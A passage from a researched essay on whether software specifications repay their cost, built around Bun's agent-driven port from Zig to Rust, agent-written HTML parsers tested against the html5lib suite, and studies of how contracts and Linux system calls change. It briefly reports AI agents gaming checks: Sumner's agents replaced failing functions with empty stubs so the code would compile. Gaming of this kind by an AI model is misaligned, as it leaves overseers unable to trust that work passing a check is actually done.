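Breunig wrote the whenwords tests so that programs in any language could use them. Other developers have run AI-written code against much larger suites. The team behind Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, replaced almost all of Bun's code and checked the new code against Bun's own tests. Several people have separately had agents write HTML parsers, checking them against a suite that none of them owns.

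### What stood in for Bun's specification

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside the browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and a bundler, which combines source files into one. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) attributes many of Bun's crashes and leaks to memory the program released too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in ordinary code, and the language releases most memory automatically.

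The Zig program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files, and Sumner mentions no written specification. As in the zlib and Rocq projects, the agents worked from existing material, in this case the test suite and the Zig source. The tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun as a user's program would, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner wanted the Rust code to look like a direct translation, so the agents worked file by file, and reviewing agents compared each Rust file with its Zig original.

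### Eleven days of translation

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. A group of agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, agents translated the rest, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied their corrections. When the same fault kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of the code.

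The first complete translation did not compile, and fixing its structure exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Once the code ran, the agents worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the team's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026, eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the code. He puts the model usage at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

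The Rust code has about 780,000 lines. At the 200 lines an hour assumed in earlier sections, one person would need 3,900 hours to read it. Sumner read a lot of it beside the Zig code, but mostly to check that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. The hours he didn't spend reading shouldn't be counted as saved, because he writes that the realistic alternative to the AI-written port was no port at all.

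### Faults that passed 60,000 tests

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a check that programmers leave in the code to catch their own mistakes. In simplified form:

```
Zig     assert(insertStale(file) == expected)           runs in every build
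Rust    debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)   removed from release builds
```

The call inside the check also added a file to the records that Bun's development server needs to reload changed pages. The Rust version therefore worked in debug builds, which programmers use during development, but sometimes failed in the release builds that users install.

In another case an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code had a block size of 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The test suite evidently never reached the lower limit, but some real projects did. That limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, which is the risk of using an old program as the standard. A third regression crashed Bun on UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes, whereas the Zig code had ignored the last byte.

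The Zig source defined the behavior in all three cases, so the agents had a complete specification. But only other agents checked the Rust code against that source, by reading both versions. The mechanical check was the test suite, which covered none of the three cases.

The suite had also missed many bugs in the Zig version. Sumner counts 128 in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. One of them leaked about 3 MB each time a program called the bundler, so 2,000 builds used 6.7 GB of memory, compared with 0.6 GB in the Rust version.

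A test can also require more than it should. One test for Bun's parser of TOML, a configuration format, used an input with 25,000 nested tables and required an error, presumably because the Zig parser ran out of stack space at that depth. The Rust parser uses less stack space and read the input successfully, so it failed the test. Sumner says that the team skipped or deleted no tests, but this doesn't rule out editing them. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report, critics complained that the team had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Editing would be the right response to the TOML test. The critics may have meant worse cases, but Techzine gives no examples.

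Some faults are hard for such tests to reveal. The blog post *Rust on My Bun* mentions a GitHub issue claiming that the merged code fails even basic checks with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports operations whose result the language leaves undefined. Code with such operations can pass every test because the current compiler happens to produce the expected behavior, then fail after a later compiler update. Sumner says that the team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler cannot fully check memory use.

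The team also added continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers after the merge. By July the fuzzers had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. So the parsers held up well, at least against the kinds of failure a fuzzer can detect.

Outside users provide a further check. Prisma, a database company, had two problems with the old version: memory leaks, and connections that never recovered after a virtual machine paused and resumed. The Rust version handled both situations when Prisma tried them, but Prisma warns that the translated code still needs review. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program.

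### One replacement and two Zig forks

The Rust version replaced the Zig one. According to gu-log's *Bun Moving to Rust Should Not Have Become a Language War* (2026), Sumner's pull request removed the remaining 1,290 Zig files, and version 1.3.14 was the last Zig release. In the opening formula, N is therefore 2 and k is 1. The suite served as the specification for one complete rewrite, and its use in ordinary testing had already justified the effort of writing it.

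Two outside groups have continued developing Bun's Zig code. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes Buz, which starts from the last commit before the switch to Rust and aims to pass all the new tests that Bun's team writes for the Rust version. If Buz succeeds, the same test suite will serve as the specification for two maintained versions, one in Zig and one in Rust. The other fork, Cruller, covers only the part of Bun that runs finished programs.

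The eleven days also leave out the work between the merge and a release. The first stable Rust version, 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, so the team took several times as long to release the code as to produce it. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists a series of missed dates starting with 7 July and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. He is an unhappy former enthusiast, and the port does not explain the whole delay, because version 1.4 also contained many new features.

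### One HTML suite and a family of parsers

An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of elements. Much of the difficulty comes from broken markup, such as `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes `<b>` while the `<p>` inside it is still open and then closes an `<i>` that was never opened. The HTML5 standard defines the correct tree for broken markup too, so that all browsers treat it alike. One of its rules, called the Noah's Ark clause, lets the parser keep track of at most three identical formatting elements.

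The html5lib project, which wrote a parser in Python, started the conformance suite that these parsers share. Developers of the Servo browser engine used it to help build html5ever, a fast parser in Rust. Published totals range from 8,500 to 9,200 tests, probably because people count them differently.

Emil Stenström chose HTML parsing for coding agents because the tests already existed. He writes in Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that his first Python version passed under 1% of them. The agents raised this to 100%, but the parser was three times slower than html5lib. An agent then rewrote the tokenizer, the part that splits the text into tags, in 690 lines of Rust, a language Stenström does not know, which barely brought the speed up to html5lib's. He threw the code away and started again from under 1%, this time with html5ever as a model. The agents reached 100%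 again, then optimized the new parser against the same tests until it was faster than html5lib.

These rewrites amortize the specification in the sense of the opening section. The agents wrote two complete parsers, replaced one component with a version in another language, and repeatedly changed the code for speed, all without anyone editing the standard or the expected results. Stenström did the work in his spare time over a couple of months. He reviewed the code as it went in, although he says he still doesn't know HTML5 properly.

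The ports took much less time. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) describes giving Codex the Python code and the tests, and typing eight prompts in all. About four hours later he had 9,000 lines of JavaScript, during which time he had also bought a Christmas tree and watched a film. At list prices the model usage would have come to about $29. The agent's own summary reported these results:

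| Part of the suite | Tests | Passed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 6,810 | 6,810 | 0 |
| Tree construction | 1,782 | 1,770 | 12 |
| Serializer | 230 | 230 | 0 |
| Character encoding | 83 | 82 | 1 |
| Total | 8,905 | 8,892 | 13 |

All 13 skipped tests require a browser that runs scripts.

*swift-justhtml* (Willison, 2025) lists two more versions that appeared within days, Anil Madhavapeddy's in OCaml and Kyle Howells's in Swift. Howells built his with coding agents and the same tests, and also timed four of the parsers. The Rust parser html5ever took 303 milliseconds, the JavaScript one 1,035, the Swift one 1,313 and the Python one 4,189. The tests don't check speed, so a parser 14 times slower than another can satisfy them equally well.

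Stenström ran the tests on several older parsers, which did much worse. The reference implementation, html5lib, passed 88%, and the popular Python parser lxml passed 1%. The tests concentrate on input that is hard to parse, and people evidently get plenty of use out of lxml even though it fails nearly all of them.

Reading Willison's JavaScript at 200 lines an hour would take 45 hours, and he spent a small part of one evening on the project. The tests made this possible because they require almost no human time per parser. But he ends his post by asking what it would take to trust such code in production, and passing the tests doesn't settle that question.

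### What a finite suite leaves open

A specification of an HTML parser gives the right tree for every possible document. A suite gives it for a few thousand documents. The following program passes every test:

```
parse(document):
  if document is in the test files    return the stored answer
  otherwise                           return an empty page
```

Nobody would write this on purpose, but the C compiler in the opening section had hard-coded values of the same kind. A small codebase gives some protection. JustHTML has about 3,000 lines, fewer than one for every two tests, so it can't contain a stored answer for each. A short program that passes thousands of varied tests must implement many of the rules behind them. This argument is weaker for the JavaScript port, which has about as many lines as there are tests, although it came from the short Python version.

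Stenström did fit his code to the tests in a different way. He measured which lines the tests ran, found that large parts of the parser never ran, and concluded that they were unnecessary. The agents deleted them, which reduced the code that builds the tree from 786 lines to 453 and made the parser faster. His conclusion is right only if the tests cover everything the standard requires. He later worried that he had removed too much and had an agent write a fuzzer that produced deliberately awkward HTML. The fuzzer broke the parser, so he had each failure fixed and added as a new test, after which the parser handled 3 million generated pages without a crash. He did not run the fuzzer before the deletions, and he doesn't say whether they caused any of the failures.

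Parsing 3 million pages without a crash is limited evidence that a parser is correct. The standard defines a result for every input, so a crash is always a fault, but a parser can build the wrong tree without crashing. Differential testing against html5ever could find wrong trees, but Stenström does not report doing any. It would miss any errors that the Python version copied from html5ever, whose logic it follows.

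Agents sometimes try to pass a check instead of achieving its goal, even when the check isn't a test suite. When Sumner's agents had to make the Rust code compile, some did so by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stubs. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The test suite would have caught only the stubs that some test exercised.

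Bun's team has since used a better method to test another port. In October 2026 it added a type checker for TypeScript, translated from typescript-go, Microsoft's Go version. The new checker passes all 51,210 checks in TypeScript's conformance suite. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, considers this insufficient for such a complex program, so the team also took 72 popular open-source projects and misconfigured them, for example by leaving out packages that they need. It ran both type checkers on each project and required every error to match in file, line, column and error code. On one of Anthropic's code libraries, the two reported the same 596 errors in all 16 configurations. This is differential testing against a live program. It covers misconfigurations that test authors rarely think of, but it is possible only while Microsoft's version exists to compare with.

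### Who can change the tests

HTML parser authors do not control the tests. An implementer can skip a test, as Willison's agent did, but the expected tree stays the same, and a user can run the same test files on any two parsers. Stenström's JustHTML required no additional work on the standard, and neither did the JavaScript, OCaml and Swift versions. Processor instruction sets are shared in a similar way, but by chip companies instead of hobbyists.

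Bun's developers control the program and most of its tests, and they change both. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's notes on upgrading, lists four things that stopped working between 1.3.14 and 1.4.4. For example, reading from a paused stream now returns one chunk instead of everything in the buffer, and Bun now rejects a configuration file with unquoted text, which it used to accept. Bun's release notes cover the breaking changes in 1.4, so at least some of these changes were deliberate. The rewrite shipped in the same release, so a user whose program fails can't easily tell a deliberate change from a porting mistake.

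The suite also grows with the product. Bun is partly meant to replace Node.js, an older JavaScript runtime, and the team has added 1,517 tests from Node.js's own suite since version 1.3, according to the release post from Bun (2026). For this part of its behavior, Bun follows a standard that somebody else sets, as the HTML parsers do. The team rewrote Bun's HTTP module in that period, and Bun now passes 403 of Node.js's 415 HTTP tests, 193 more than before. Coverage elsewhere is uneven. Bun passes only 22 of 110 tests for the module that debuggers use.

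A team's tests for its own product also become less independent if the same agents write the tests and the code. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from Claude prompting Claude. People wrote, or at least prompted for, most of Bun's older tests, and the port had to pass tests whose authors knew nothing about the Rust code. The next rewrite will have a larger test suite, but agents will probably have written much of it while looking at the code it tests.

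## How often specifications change compared with code

Developers could rewrite the HTML parsers as often as they liked because the HTML standard stayed the same. Bun's developers, by contrast, replaced their code and changed what their product does in the same release. Many software owners are probably in Bun's position, and for them a specification is worth the effort only if enough of their changes affect only the code.

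### Fixed problems and moving ones

The computer scientist Meir Lehman described this difference in 1980. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog post summarizing his paper, explains the types of program he distinguished. A specification completely defines what an S-program has to do. A DEFLATE decompressor comes close, because the standard defines the output for every valid file and the programmer only has to implement it correctly.

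An E-program automates a human activity and becomes part of the world that it models. For example, if a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street, the street becomes busy, and the developers have to decide how the app should account for the effects of its own advice. They could hardly have specified that before anyone used the app. Lehman also defined an intermediate type, P-programs, for real-world problems that people can state only approximately, such as forecasting the weather.

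According to Lehman, P- and E-programs either keep changing or become steadily less useful. He concluded that proofs have a limited role for E-programs, since a formally correct program may be useless and one that violates its specification may work well enough.

Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, reports that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance. This figure does not clearly support amortization, because he counted every change after the first version as maintenance, including repairs, improvements and extensions. It therefore combines changes to the code alone with changes to what the program must do. His evidence for the laws was also thin, and a commenter on a blog summary of the paper wrote that researchers today would ignore so small a data set.

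Heavy use can also keep requirements from changing. Many organizations rely on AWS's authorization engine in their work, so its developers had to keep its behavior fixed. Knowing that people use a program in a changing world is therefore not enough to predict how often its specification will change.

### The share of changes that matters

In the opening section's illustrative figures for one live version, the specification adds half an hour to a behavior change but saves 2 hours on a change to the code alone, because a half-hour re-check replaces 2.5 hours of reading. As a rough guide, the specification therefore saves time on changes if more than one in five leave it unchanged, not counting the hours people spent writing it.

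Only a small share of changes has to leave the specification alone for the approach to break even, but that share rises quickly if specifications are hard to edit. If each edit takes 10 hours instead of 2.5, a behavior change loses 8 hours, and four in five changes have to leave the specification alone.

Ten hours is plausible. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, summarizes a talk by Pamela Zave about her formal model of network architecture. She said 62% of the model's text exists only to validate the rest, so anyone who changes the model probably has to change some of that text too. The estimate also leaves out proof repair, which took about a person-year for one change to seL4.

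### Contracts in 21 projects

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) provides the most direct measurement. A contract is a short specification that programmers write inside the code. It usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when a function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. A class invariant must hold for an object between calls. The program can check all of these as it runs.

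The sample was 21 open-source projects: eight in Eiffel, a language with built-in contracts, seven in C# and six in Java. Together they had 7,756 revisions, and about 830,000 lines in their latest versions. For each revision, the researchers' tool identified the functions whose code had changed and checked whether their preconditions or postconditions had changed too. They then counted two kinds of revision for each project:

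- revisions in which at least one function changed along with its contract
- revisions in which at least one function changed and its contract did not

A revision could count once toward each total, so a few enormous commits could not dominate the result.

The second total was larger in all 21 projects, since the test statistic had the most extreme value possible for a sample of that size. When Estler and colleagues left out functions without contracts, the difference was smaller but still significant. Judging by the test statistic, the second total was then smaller in at least two projects.

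These tests show that code usually changes more often than contracts, but they don't show how many code changes there are for each contract change, the ratio needed to calculate amortization.

The choice of projects also favors stable specifications. Estler and colleagues looked only for projects that used contracts seriously, and 38 of the 44 Java candidates did not meet their minimum for contracts and revisions. They acknowledge that several of the developers support formal specification. Most of the programs are libraries or tools for programmers, such as data structures, parsers and program verifiers, which are closer to Lehman's S-programs than most software is. Only one, a Twitter-style messaging program of 2,352 lines, appears to be made for the general public.

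A port can disturb a program's specifications, although in theory it should leave them alone. Boogie, a verification system, began as a port of a program written in Spec#, a dialect of C#. During the port, the share of functions with contracts swung widely as developers repeatedly added and removed code, then settled at around 30%. The contracts were part of the text that the developers were moving.

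### What a short contract leaves out

The contracts in these projects were mostly very simple. Between 80% and 96% of preconditions in the C# projects, and at least 88% in the Java ones, included a check that some value was not missing. Contracts that describe every element of a list were almost absent. Estler and colleagues illustrate their method with a small class that stores measurements, and one of its functions looks roughly like this:

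```
add_datum(d)
  precondition     d is not already in the list
  code             append d to the end of the list
  postcondition    the list is not empty
```

A programmer could change the code to put *d* at the front, keep the list sorted, or discard all the older measurements. The contract would still hold after any of these changes, even the last, which would be disastrous. A complete specification would have to define the list's contents and order afterward, so the programmer would have to edit it each time.

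The stability of contracts therefore only partly carries over to complete specifications. A complete specification must change whenever the intended behavior does, while a partial one changes only when the behavior it describes does. Some of the 21 projects' "code-only" changes must have altered behavior that no contract described, for example in functions without contracts.

*Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (Ferreira, Mendes and Ferreira, 2024), a larger study, found much less stability. It collected 2,390 open-source apps and, for the 2,096 that had two suitable versions, compared the contracts in the oldest with those in the newest. Its broad definition of a contract includes annotations on a function's inputs and results.

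| What happened to the contract | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32,070 | 35% |
| Precondition added or made stricter | 20,870 | 23% |
| Precondition removed or relaxed | 13,870 | 15% |
| Postcondition added or made stricter | 9,906 | 11% |
| Postcondition removed or relaxed | 5,461 | 6% |
| Minor change | 199 | under 1% |
| Not classified | 8,307 | 9% |

More than half of the cases involved a change, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that specifications lack stability. This is compatible with the findings of Estler and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. The Android study by Ferreira and colleagues compared the first and last versions of an app, which can be years apart, and did not count how often the code changed in between. A contract that changed once while its function changed fifty times would count as unstable in the Android study and stable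 in the study by Estler and colleagues.

Some of these changes may also not change what the app must do. In one of the paper's examples, a developer marked a function's toolbar argument as required, which the study counts as a stricter precondition. If the function had always crashed without a toolbar, the developer was only writing down an old requirement. If it had worked, the requirement was new, and callers that passed no toolbar would now be at fault. The classification does not distinguish between these cases.

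The apps had few contracts to begin with, and the median app went from about one per 34 methods to one per 45, so much of the new code had no contract that could change. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a study of 9,655 Python projects in which developers never updated 90.1% of type annotations after adding them. An annotation that only marks a value as a number contains little that could go out of date.

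### Ten years of Linux system calls

A program asks the Linux kernel to do something, such as read a file, by making a system call. These calls form an interface with a clear boundary, and many thousands of programs depend on it. In *Analyzing a decade of Linux system calls*, Bagherzadeh, Kahani and colleagues (2017) examined 8,770 changes made to the code behind these calls between April 2005 and December 2014.

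Only 482 of these changes, or 5%, were made to add or remove a call. They added 76 calls, about eight a year, and removed six. If the list of calls were the whole specification, 95% of the changes would not have altered it, well above the stricter threshold of 80%.

The list of calls is only part of a complete specification, which also describes what each call does with every input. A developer can change that behavior without adding a call, for example by accepting a new option. Some of the other 95% must be changes of this kind, while others repair bugs or reorganize the code, so 5% is a minimum for how often the specification of the interface changed. The number of bug fixes doesn't give the true figure, because a fix may restore the specified behavior or settle a case that nobody had specified.

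Of the 76 new calls, 40 were siblings, meaning variants of existing calls. For example, `dup3` copies a reference to an open file, as the older `dup2` does, but accepts an extra argument for options. Bagherzadeh and colleagues see the siblings as a way to reduce technical debt, the consequences of earlier design choices. The developers could not change the old calls without breaking programs, so they added better ones and kept the old. Each sibling added a call to the specification but little new ability to the kernel.

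Interfaces inside a program are less stable. Bagherzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work on Linux device drivers, which use the kernel's internal functions. From one kernel version to the next, up to 35% of the changed code could come from changes that had to be made to the kernel and its drivers together. Many of those changes would not have affected a specification of what user programs can see, but a separate specification for every internal module would have needed constant edits.

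They also mention two studies of changes to the interfaces of software libraries. In one, almost 28% of the changes were breaking, meaning they could stop existing callers from working. In the other, more than 80% of the breaking changes were refactorings, such as renaming or moving a function. The 28% is a share of interface changes, not of all code changes, so it does not show how often a library's owner would have to edit a specification. The second figure is encouraging. Renaming a function usually requires an edit to the specification, but a reviewer can approve it in minutes because the function still does the same thing.

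### Specifications and code in AI-assisted projects

These studies observed people editing code by hand. AI agents could raise the share of code-only changes by making optimizations and ports easier, or lower it by making new features easier.

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* documents one revision to the specification in its banking project. Its author, Eitan Farchi, first specified one-time transfers between accounts, and ChatGPT generated a 106-line Python program. He then added a clock, a set of planned transfers and recurring payments to the specification, and asked for a program that implemented the whole extended specification. The new program had 265 lines.

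The specification and the code therefore changed together. Only the lemma about the conservation of money stayed the same, because a planned transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later. Farchi writes that fees or interest would require a different statement. He also left unfinished a rule that a real bank would certainly want, requiring an account to hold enough money before a scheduled payment falls due. One revision isn't enough to calculate how often a specification changes, but it shows that some parts can change much faster than others.

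The project also had a small case of drift, in which two descriptions of the same program stop agreeing. Farchi's method calls for writing formal interfaces in the notation Z before generating code, but he had the AI system write them afterward. Their first version did not connect an account to its owner, so a transfer naming one user could take money from another user's account, which the original text had ruled out. The proof could not reveal the omission, because such a transfer also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi noticed it when he reviewed the interfaces.

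Contracts are partly protected against drift because the program checks them as it runs. If a developer changes a function but forgets to update its contract, the next test run may fail. Prose specifications have no such check, and Breunig built Plumb to provide one.

Chechik and colleagues write that researchers have explored specification maintenance less than the tools that use specifications. One working group at their seminar listed among its open questions how to manage a specification once people customize the generated code by hand. Another was concerned about bias when the same model generates both the code and the specification. The two can then agree after a change that nobody wanted, so a tool that only checks for drift between them would not detect the problem.

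It also matters whether agents regenerate the code or edit it. Farchi had his program regenerated from the full text, and Di Santi and Monperrus did the same in their experiments. In the larger projects, such as Jas, Bun and Cedar, agents and people mostly edited existing code.

Editing carries less risk of losing undocumented behavior, but an owner who only edits saves at most about 2 hours at a time at the illustrative rates, instead of 45 for each complete implementation.

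### Three ways to limit edits

The owner of a specification can also arrange it so that fewer changes touch it, or so that each change affects fewer implementations.

Part of a program can have a stable specification while the rest keeps changing. Lehman thought that developers could always divide a P- or E-program into modules that were all S-programs, at least for the time being. In the navigation app, finding the shortest route through a map with given travel times is an S-program, but deciding which travel times to use and whether to keep traffic off a residential street is not. The owner can specify the route finder completely and have agents rewrite it for speed many times, while people review the rest as usual.

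The saving then covers only the core, which may be a small part of the code and not the part that users complain about. Somebody also has to draw the boundary before knowing what will change. Farchi's lemma depends on where that boundary falls. If the accounts include one belonging to the bank, a fee is just another transfer and the total stays the same. Otherwise, the first fee invalidates the lemma. A wrong guess can take a great deal of work to correct, as it did with seL4's reply capabilities. Even when the core holds, someone has to show that the parts work together, and the seminar's participants listed combining separate proofs into an argument about a whole system as a major problem.

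The owner of a specification can freeze each dated edition and publish changes as a new one. This works well for chips, and RISC-V does it with its manuals. Implementers state which edition they follow, so a new edition does not make an old implementation wrong.

For software, the drawback is that old editions stay in use. Bagherzadeh and colleagues cite a study that found Android developers took around 14 months to adopt a changed interface. An owner with five ports that must each support the two latest editions has ten combinations to check instead of five. A security fix may have to go into both editions. Auditing stays small because the auditor reads only the differences between editions, but an implementation that supports both also needs code to tell them apart.

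A specification's owner can leave the existing text unchanged and put each new feature in a separate optional extension. Implementations that skip an extension need no new work. Linux is similar in practice, because a new system call is available on a processor architecture only after developers activate it there.

The burden moves to users of the implementations, who can no longer assume that a feature exists. Juszkiewicz (2020), in *system calls by kernel version*, counted 595 system calls, of which only 153 were supported on every architecture. His total includes architectures that Linux has since dropped, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is for current machines. He also found that most architectures usually add a new call within two or three kernel releases, while Bagherzadeh and colleagues found delays of years in some cases.

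Extensions also multiply the combinations an implementation might support, and ten independent extensions allow 1,024 of them. Nobody would build them all, but the specification has to make sense for each one, and two extensions that are harmless separately may conflict when an implementer includes both. The owner can rarely remove an extension because each has its own users, so the auditor of the full specification has more to read every year, including features that newer ones have replaced.
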